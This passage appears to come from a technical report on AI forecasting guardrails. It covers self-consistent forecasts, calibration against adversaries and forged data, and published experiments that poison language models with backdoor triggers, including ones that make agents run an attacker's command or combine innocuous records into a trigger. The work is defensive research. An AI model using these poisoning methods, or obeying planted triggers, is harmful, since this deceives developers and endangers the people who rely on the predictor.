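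The audited criteria for choosing which number to release need care, especially the fallback for cases where no number is self-consistent. That fallback minimizes the gap between the forecast and its predicted consequence. Suppose the hospital's threshold for the pumps were 2% instead of 1%, and the risk were still 3% with the update and zero without it. Releasing 2% would block the update and leave a gap of two points. Releasing 1.99% would lead the hospital to install the update and leave a gap of about one point, so the rule would select 1.99%. The guardrail should then withhold the number, because releasing it raises the predicted risk from zero to 3%, but the guardrail relies on the same predictor's estimates.

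An adversary who shapes those estimates can remove the safe options. In the bank example, the software would normally release a forecast of 10% because it leads to the least harm. Someone betting against the bank could plant accounts of reassuring forecasts that caused panics. If the predictor learned from these that any low forecast would cause a panic, 90% might be the only self-consistent forecast left. The adversary would also have to make withholding the forecast look equally dangerous, or the guardrail would withhold it. If both efforts succeeded, the software would release 90% and a run would follow with a probability of 90%. The forecast would be accurate, so checking it against the outcome would not reveal the planted accounts.

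### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig objects that counterfactual answers describe a world where nobody reads the forecast, which is not the world of someone who has just read it. This is a good objection for the drug forecast and the pump update, but not for a warning meant to describe what happens without intervention.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if reported. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower one would start a decline toward 10% and a slightly higher one would start a rise toward 90%. An oracle that reports any one of these numbers makes a decision about the founder's future that she didn't ask it to make. Heitzig therefore proposes reporting a set of probabilities.

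It isn't enough to require that the true probability after the announcement lie somewhere in the set. The set containing only 10% meets this condition, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 100% meets it too, but it is useless. Heitzig's stronger condition covers readers who act on only part of the answer. A set C qualifies if

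C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the true probability of success when people act on the part C′. Every number in the set must result from some way of reading the set, and no way of reading it may lead to a number outside.

Several sets may qualify, but there is always a smallest one, called the least fixed point. It exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem from order theory, because adding numbers to a set can only add possible reactions. Software can approach this set from below, starting with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer (40% in the example). It then adds the reaction to a forecast of 40% (about 31%), then the reactions to every combination of these numbers, and so on. If the forecast has no influence, the procedure stops at once with a single number.

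For the start-up, the set covers roughly 10% to 26%, with some scattered points up to 40%. It doesn't include 80% or 90%, because a process that starts at 40% never reaches them. Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-consistent number. It reports 10% to 90%, which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but gives the founder little information. The oracle doesn't choose in either case, but its designers still have to decide which version to use. A guardrail could act on the highest probability of harm in a set, which would make it more cautious when the answer is uncertain.

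Heitzig treats the reaction f as given, so someone who controls the predictor's beliefs can still control the answer. In the simpler version, which reports an interval, changing one belief by two points can turn a warning into an endorsement. If the predictor believes that the start-up has a 79% chance without a forecast, the interval is 10% to 79%. If planted reviews raise that belief to 81%, the interval becomes 81% to 90%.

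### One false belief, several wrong answers

To see how the same tampering affects each method in the drug example, suppose planted records make the predictor underestimate the chance of a shortage by ten percentage points, both without a forecast and after every possible forecast. The tampering doesn't change how hospitals react to forecasts.

| What the system reports | With accurate beliefs | With shaped beliefs | True probability after the shaped report |
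|---|---|---|---|
| The number with the best Brier score | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| A self-consistent number | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| The probability if nobody reads the answer | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Heitzig's interval | 40% to 60% | 30% to 40% | 45% to 50% |

The second row applies to Scientist AI and to competing predictors that share the false belief. The last row assumes that hospitals react to an interval no more strongly than to the numbers within it. The interval from accurate beliefs contains the true probability, but the one from beliefs shaped by the adversary doesn't.

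Reliable outcomes would expose this error fairly quickly. After 100 forecasts of 40%, about 50 shortages would occur instead of 40, a gap of about twice the usual chance variation. But each outcome shows only what happens after the forecast the system released, so those 100 cases would correct the belief about what happens after 40% and leave the reaction to 60% as an extrapolation. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unreleased answers as an open question. A supplier who changes its behavior only at certain forecasts could make such an extrapolation wrong.

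## What calibration guarantees against hostile data and self-referential questions

One test of calibration is to take 100 forecasts of 40% and check whether about 40 of the events happened. Some forecasting methods provably pass such tests even when an adversary chooses every outcome. This may not be enough protection for a guardrail, because the guarantee covers only averages over many forecasts and requires the forecaster to learn the true outcome each time.

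### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, learns what happened, and updates by Bayes' rule. Somebody picks out a set of days, such as those with a forecast close to 30%, using only what was known before each outcome. Dawid proved that if the set keeps growing, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event shrinks to zero with probability one. Each error averages zero given what the forecaster knew at the time, so the errors can't keep adding up in one direction.

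However, this "probability one" comes from the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, so this person expects perfect calibration. A predictor misled by forged data is in a similar position. If a vendor forges four clean reports for each of 1,000 pump updates, the predictor gives each update a 0.7% chance of being faulty and expects about seven faulty updates, but about 100 will be faulty.

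Dawid found the theorem troubling. Even if events forecast at 50% have happened 80% of the time for years, a coherent forecaster has to remain certain that the gap will close. Dawid thought this would be harmless for a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regarded it as infallible and will change or discard it when it fails. Users of a guardrail can do the same only if they have an independent record of what happened.

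The theorem also assumes feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without it, a forecaster facing a set of similar events expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent. Suppose that, after reading all the reports, a more suspicious predictor gives a 10% chance that the vendor forged every one of them. It then puts the risk for each update at

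0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.6%.

But over many updates, the rate of faults will be close to either 0.7% or 10%, not 1.6%. This predictor has reason to warn users that its forecasts for this vendor may all be wrong in the same direction.

### The contrarian adversary

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can be. In its proof, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, the chance could be 90% when the forecast is below 50%, and 10% otherwise. The chance must jump at some point, because if it varied continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would match the chance it produced.

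Dawid published a simpler version in the same year, which *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) restates. The event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 30% is therefore 70 points too low, because the event happens, and a forecast of 80% is 80 points too high, because it doesn't. Among all the days with the same forecast, the event happens either every time or never, so the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is at least 50 points. The average gap is therefore also at least 50 points, whatever method the forecaster uses.

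The adversary only has to know the forecast before choosing the outcome. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, anyone with a copy of the rule and its inputs can work out the forecast in advance. A pump vendor with access to the hospital's predictor could run it before each release, then ship a faulty version if the predicted chance of a fault is below 1% and a sound version otherwise. Because the hospital installs an update only when that prediction is below 1%, it would install every faulty update and none of the sound ones.

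### How randomized forecasts escape

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any adversary. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) reports that the result was so unexpected that several journals rejected it without review because they thought it could not be true.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The contrarian no longer knows which side of 50% the forecast will be on. If it makes the event happen on half of the days, the event happens after about half of the 49% forecasts and about half of the 51% forecasts, so both are off by only one point. If it makes the event happen more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a general method that randomizes only between two very close forecasts.

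Hart's proof starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day, the forecaster works out the probability of the event and rounds it to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an average error of at most 1/(2N). Chance variation over T days adds at most ½√(N/T), which is also 1/(2N) when T is N³, so the total is then at most 1/N.

The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite two-player games, the forecaster also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against every adversary, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one it faces. By this bound, an average error of ten points takes 1,000 forecasts, and an error of one point takes a million. A hospital with a 1% threshold might want an error of a tenth of a point,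 which takes a billion forecasts.

The adversary may know the forecasting method and all past forecasts and outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes it as seeing everything except the randomization. The adversary must fix each outcome before it sees that day's forecast. A vendor who must hand over the software before the predictor randomizes its forecast meets this condition. People who react to a published forecast do not, and if they react like the contrarian, randomization can't restore exact calibration.

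### How fast the error can shrink

To measure the total calibration error over T forecasts, researchers take the difference between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied for each forecast value, then add up the absolute differences. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total on the order of T^(2/3).

Nobody improved on this for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit improvement, an exponent of 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Their proof shows that a forecaster achieving this exists but gives no efficient way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides an efficient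 method, again with an unspecified exponent below two thirds.

The table gives the best known rates, with the average error they imply for a million forecasts if constant factors are ignored.

| Measure | Best known guarantee | Proven lower limit | Average error over a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 | Between 0.18 and 0.95 points |
| Smooth calibration | √T | √T | About 0.1 points |

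Smooth calibration treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, whereas the ordinary measure can jump when forecasts change by tiny amounts. For example, if half of all events happen and every forecast is 50%, the ordinary error is zero, but it becomes very large if each forecast is a slightly different number close to 50%. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that no forecaster can guarantee a smooth calibration error that grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of forecasts.

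Their adversary makes the event more likely when past forecasts have been too low overall, and less likely when they have been too high. A forecaster who tries to compensate becomes miscalibrated in a different way. If the accumulated error reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end so the error can never shrink. Ji and Gu show that an adversary who knows the forecasting method can force an error of the same order with a sequence written entirely in advance. Someone who poisons a fixed dataset is in this position.

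### Defensive forecasting

Smooth calibration doesn't require randomized forecasts. In defensive forecasting, which Vovk and colleagues introduced, the forecaster imagines a skeptic who bets against any pattern of errors in the record. The skeptic's stake, S(p), is positive if forecasts near p have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

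The forecaster looks for a probability p at which the skeptic's stake is zero. If the stake is positive at every p, it forecasts 100%, and if the stake is negative at every p, it forecasts 0%. As long as the stake varies continuously with p, one of these options is always available, so the skeptic never gains, even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. Against the contrarian, the forecasts drift toward 50%, some just below and some just above, and no continuous test can distinguish the two groups.

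A hospital with a sharp threshold does treat forecasts just below and just above it differently. The earlier pump update has a 3% risk only if the forecast is below 1%, so a defensive forecaster would settle around 1%, just below it a third of the time and at or just above it otherwise. Injuries would follow 1% of these forecasts on average, so the forecasts would pass a smooth test. But patients would face a 3% risk each time the hospital installed the update. Ji and Gu recommend the smooth measure for users who respond smoothly to forecasts, which a guardrail with a cutoff does not do.

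### Passing a test without knowing anything

In the tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) show that a forecaster can do well on some measures while knowing very little. One method forecasts zero the first time and then always forecasts the previous outcome. After 1,000 pump installations with 30 injuries, its average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the 3% injury rate. Used as a guardrail, it would block each update that came right after an injury and allow all the others. Full calibration requires keeping more records but doesn't require any more knowledge of pumps.

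A stricter test doesn't solve this if it ends after a fixed number of forecasts and uses only the forecasts and outcomes. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if such a test passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, then a randomized method designed using only knowledge of the test can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to many tests without a fixed end, and Shmaya extended it further.

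Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem either. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) point out that a score can be used to compare two forecasters, but it shows whether one forecaster is good only if the tester already knows how predictable the outcomes are. For example, a log loss of 0.69 is as good as a forecaster can expect on fair coin tosses, but it would be terrible for predicting whether the sun will rise.

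These theorems concern forecasters designed to pass a known test, and Scientist AI is not designed that way. They still matter because they show that a predictor can have a good calibration record without understanding its subject. Developers who choose between designs by their calibration records might therefore favor one that is only good at correcting its own averages.

Some tests resist manipulation, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that they must use what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. These predictions are hard to get from a human expert, but testers can easily ask an AI predictor what it would forecast if, for example, the first ten trials of an update had failed. Even so, an ignorant forecaster may go an extremely long time before failing such a test.

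Ignorant forecasters are also easier to detect when their computing power is limited. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems. In its example, as described in the 2011 survey, the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors, so a forecaster who can't factor the number can't predict the rest. The survey concludes that passing a simple test is weak evidence when the forecaster is vastly more complicated than the test. This applies to a calibration chart for a large neural network.

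Another approach is to compare forecasters. According to the survey, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that a simple test can identify the better of two experts if one of them knows the true probabilities. If neither knows them, as would be true of two predictors trained on the same forged reports, both may still look informed.

### Guarantees need true outcomes

All the methods for staying calibrated against an adversary compare each forecast with the recorded outcome. If the vendor gets injuries reclassified, as in the retraining example, the forecasts will match the false records and the guarantee will still hold.

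If an adversary falsifies a fraction η of the outcomes, the average calibration error against the truth exceeds the error against the records by at most η, because each falsified outcome changes one of the differences in the total by at most one. With 1% of outcomes falsified, a forecaster that is within 0.1 percentage points of the records is within 1.1 percentage points of the truth on average. But the adversary can use all the falsified outcomes on one topic, where the error can then be much larger than the average.

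A guardrail has to answer many questions whose outcomes are never observed, including questions about blocked updates. Many of the latent statements in Scientist AI's training also never get a verified answer. Logic can still reveal some errors in these cases. If a predictor gives 2% to "the update is faulty" and 90% to "the update is not faulty", at least one number is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

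*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) uses this idea to derive lower limits on calibration error that can be computed without knowing outcomes. For a single question with an uncertain answer, every such limit is zero. Forged reports also create no contradiction that these checks could detect. If forged reports lead a Bayesian predictor to lower "faulty" to 0.7%, it raises "not faulty" to 99.3%, and the two still add up to 100%.

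### A hundred answers in a million

Suppose a predictor answers a million questions and 100 of them are safety-critical. It gives harm a probability of 1% in each of the 100 cases, but the true rate is 90%. All its other answers are perfectly calibrated. The critical answers then add

100 × (0.90 − 0.01) / 1,000,000 = 0.000089

to the average calibration error, which is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The predictor implied that one of these cases would end in harm, and 90 do.

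The difference barely changes the score under a proper scoring rule, raising the average squared error by about 0.00008. A calibration chart groups the critical cases with every other answer of 1%. If there are 50,000 other such answers, harm follows 590 of the 50,100 in the group, or 1.2%, which looks like a small error spread over many answers. An auditor who checks 10,000 answers at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the critical ones.

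An adversary who targets a single product can therefore leave the overall record almost unchanged.

### What multicalibration adds

Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated overall and within each group on a list, and the groups can overlap. A hospital might list each vendor, each pump model, and all questions where a wrong answer could kill somebody. In the example, the last group would contain the 100 critical cases. Ten true outcomes from it would be enough to expose the problem, because about nine would be harmful.

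The definition in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights each group's error by the group's share of all questions, so an error of 89 points in a group that makes up 0.01% of the questions counts as only 0.000089. To keep the error within such a group below one point, the weighted error has to stay below 0.000001.

The paper bounds the part of the error that comes from having a limited sample. With K possible forecast values, |G| groups and T records, this part is at most a constant times

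√((K + log(2|G|) + 1) / T).

With 100 forecast values and 1,000 groups, it takes about 100 trillion records to bring this to one in a million, ignoring the constant. Having a billion groups instead of 1,000 increases that by only about 13%. By this bound, small groups raise the number of records needed far more than long lists of groups do, so developers would do better to collect outcomes for the small critical groups directly than to wait for enough random ones. But long lists also matter when outcomes arrive one at a time. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that combining a separate guarantee for each group loses the best rate for ordinary calibration if the number of groups grows even logarithmically with the number of forecasts.

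Developers also have to name the groups in advance, and an adversary will look for one they left out. Suppose the vendor's trigger is a three-word phrase in the release notes. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion such phrases. The formula allows for that many groups, although checking them all would take a lot of computing. But even checking the right phrase would not expose the trigger, because the only records that contain it are the ones the vendor planted, and all of them report safe installations. The predictor would look perfectly calibrated on that group until a patient was injured.

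In theory, a forecaster can be calibrated on every group that a computer program could define. Foster and Vohra's survey describes such a result, published in 2003 by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra. It guarantees that forecasts will eventually match the frequencies in every group that keeps growing, but it puts no limit on how long this takes, and an attacker may need to use the trigger only once.

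Dawid's theorem also applies to groups of questions, since it allows any choice of days made before the outcomes are known. A Bayesian predictor therefore expects to be calibrated on the critical questions and on the release notes with the trigger. It expects this whether or not the data misled it, as with overall calibration.

### Questions about the predictor's own output

Some questions have no correct answer even without an adversary. Consider the sentence "the predictor gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the predictor answers 30%, the sentence is true and the answer should have been 100%. If it answers 70%, the sentence is false and the answer should have been 0%. The contrarian is now built into the question, so a search for a self-consistent number will fail.

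*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an idealized reasoner that can handle self-referential sentences. It assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so the price acts as a probability. No efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

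For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to p. Suppose p is 50% and the price kept returning to 40%. The sentences would be true on those days, and a trader who bought at 0.40 would gain 0.60 each time. If the price kept returning to 60%, a trader could sell at 0.60 and keep the full amount, because the sentences would be false. Either strategy would bring unlimited profits, so the price has to approach 50%. The bets have to vary continuously with the price, as in defensive forecasting, so traders can't exploit the tiny differences from 50% that decide whether each sentence is true.

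*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares these sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that the day of execution will come as a surprise. It also states a theorem about self-knowledge. If the reasoner assigns a sentence a probability clearly between 20% and 30%, it will in the long run be almost certain that the probability it assigns is in that range.

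These results describe the limit and don't specify how many days it takes to get close. They also depend on a fixed set of axioms. If someone slipped in a false axiom, the prices would converge on its false consequences, and no trader could profit from the mistake, because the same axioms determine what each share pays.

Reflective oracles, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, deal with self-reference by randomizing. Such an oracle answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, and the program may itself query the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly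 50%, and the rules allow either answer at the threshold, so there is no contradiction.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as a general solution to the problem of a world model that is part of the world it describes, but says that models of reasoning based on it still have major limitations. One limitation concerns computation. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a program can approach a reflective oracle's answers step by step, but the ideal reasoner built on the oracle still has unlimited computing power.

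*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies related ideas to agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their world. Starting from a Solomonoff prior, these idealized agents can form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions about each other's predictions. For example, two hospitals might each use a pure predictor to forecast a drug shortage that depends on both forecasts. The result suggests that the two predictors could in principle form consistent predictions of each other's forecasts. Their predictions could be just as consistent if both had learned from the same forged delivery records.

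## Experiments that poison language models during training

Researchers have trained language models on data they poisoned themselves to find out how many planted records it takes to change a real network. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model is close to a pure predictor because it only learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Developers turn it into an assistant afterwards.

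### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Early experiments let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, made the model favor one product over another, or favor a false comparison, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

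The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and harmless assistants. Every attack still had a measurable effect except the one that targeted harmful requests. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger datasets offer some protection. At a share of 0.1%, poisoning a dataset of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million planted tokens, and poisoning one of 10 trillion takes 10 billion.

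Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this protection may not exist. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. The poison was again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so larger models were also trained on more clean text.

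| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the increases with 250 documents were above 200. Results were similar when the two smallest models trained on half or twice the usual amount of data.

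The researchers also resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same training batch, so the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

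Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula fitted to similar experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 implies that this hundredfold increase in data requires only about three more poisoned examples, though other formulas could fit the same results.

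Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviors and that complex ones may need more data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training.

### When to expect a constant number

The number can stay constant because clean records without the trigger provide no evidence about what follows it, as in the earlier example of a trigger phrase in release notes. That example's figure of about 264 records depended on made-up probabilities, so its closeness to 250 is a coincidence.

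An ideal Bayesian predictor would need far fewer poisoned documents to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger. If ordinary text turns into gibberish at one point in 10,000, each document in which gibberish starts right after the trigger favors the trigger rule by about 13 bits. A rule that takes 40 extra bits to describe would then become more probable than the ordinary hypothesis after four such documents. The networks needed more than 100, probably because they learn slowly rather than because the evidence was weak. If so, a predictor closer to the Bayesian ideal would be easier to poison in this way.

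The argument no longer applies when clean records address the same question as the false ones. If a dataset has 30 honest reports about a pump, one ten times as large may have 300, and a vendor would have to plant ten times as many false reports to keep the same share. However, larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of this dilution.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide some evidence on attacks without a trigger. They planted text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favorable sentence than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how much poison each model's training data contained.

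| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift toward the favored company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of planted text produced similar shifts, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text. The comparison is rough, since it covers only three pairs of companies and ordinary web text may rarely compare them directly. But it suggests that the amount of planted text can matter more than its share of the training data, even when the attack has no trigger.

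In other attacks, the share of poisoned examples matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models on answers that carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was about as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The clean examples answered the same kinds of question as the poisoned ones, which may be why adding more of them diluted the effect.

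For a harder behavior, 250 documents were not enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command whenever it encountered a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the results do not establish how the number of poisoned documents needed depends on model size.

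### A theory of general damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share ε grows. In their training runs, the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and the exponent a depend on the model and how long it has trained, and a was not a whole number.

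This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean data brings the weights to the lowest point of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small share ε of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Near the lowest point, a smooth loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model of training leads to this result, so a fractional exponent requires something that is not smooth.

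Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner can limit the influence of extreme values, but a lower limit loses more of this information and a higher one gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on ε, which produces a fractional exponent. In their simplified model, a number q describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q if data are much more plentiful. For q = 3, reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 464 in the second, compared with 10,000 under the simple argument.

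The theory doesn't explain why a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents, because it describes performance on clean text and not the response to a trigger. With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the dataset grows. A backdoor can therefore keep working while its effect on ordinary measures of quality becomes too small to notice.

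### Does later training remove the backdoor?

When Souly and colleagues kept training their model on clean text, the backdoor that made it switch to German slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though all the backdoors had started out almost perfectly effective. When they instead put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

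They also tried a simple imitation of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero. This is encouraging, but the corrective examples targeted the planted behavior directly, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so well.

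Hu and colleagues tested a more realistic training sequence. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, roughly 500,000 documents, and then trained the models on clean examples of good answers, on human preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the attack's success rate against the largest model was 92.0% after the first of these three stages, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The model ran the attacker's command in about half of individual attempts. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

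Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one, although separate runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size. With 0.1% poison, the preference for the favored company rose by about 19 points in both their smallest and largest models. After training on clean assistant conversations, 7.4 points of this shift remained in the smallest model, but only 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The two studies tested different behaviors and used different later training, so it is unclear why their results differ. For a pure predictor, the results before assistant training are more relevant, because nobody would train it to be an assistant.

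### Harmless records that add up

In these attacks, at least some of the planted records display the unwanted behavior, but an attacker can also use records that look harmless individually. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona on other topics. Researchers call this weird generalization. When a model infers a trigger or its effect this way, without seeing the behavior in any record, they call the result an inductive backdoor.

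The bird names are a good example of selected data. Each is a real name from a real book, and a reviewer who checked one would notice at most some old-fashioned vocabulary. The pattern appears only across many records. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses biographical facts in a similar way, but in the prompt instead of the training data. Its 44 characters include 24 harmful ones, such as dictators and fictional villains. Each character has 16 facts about things like birthplace, hobbies and diet, which are harmless individually but together point to a particular person.

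Checking records one at a time fails when each is only weak evidence of an attack, even if together they are strong evidence. Suppose a certain kind of record is 5% more likely to appear if an attacker chose the data than if nobody did. One such record raises a 1% suspicion of an attack to only 1.05%, but two hundred independent such records raise it to 99.4%. A filter that looks at each record separately would have to let them all through or discard a great deal of legitimate data.

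Checking a suspicious batch separately can fail too, because its effect may depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it generate lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and each was a reply to a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never otherwise.

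| Planted behavior when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a marked digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

They attribute this to the contrast that clean data provide. If every list in the training data is for Michael, the data don't show whether an unusual feature of the lists comes from the task or from the name. Lists for other users show that it comes from the name. With a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weaken it.

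A hospital's developers could therefore test a vendor's records on their own, find no effect, and then activate a backdoor when they combine those records with trustworthy ones of the same kind.

### Filters and audits

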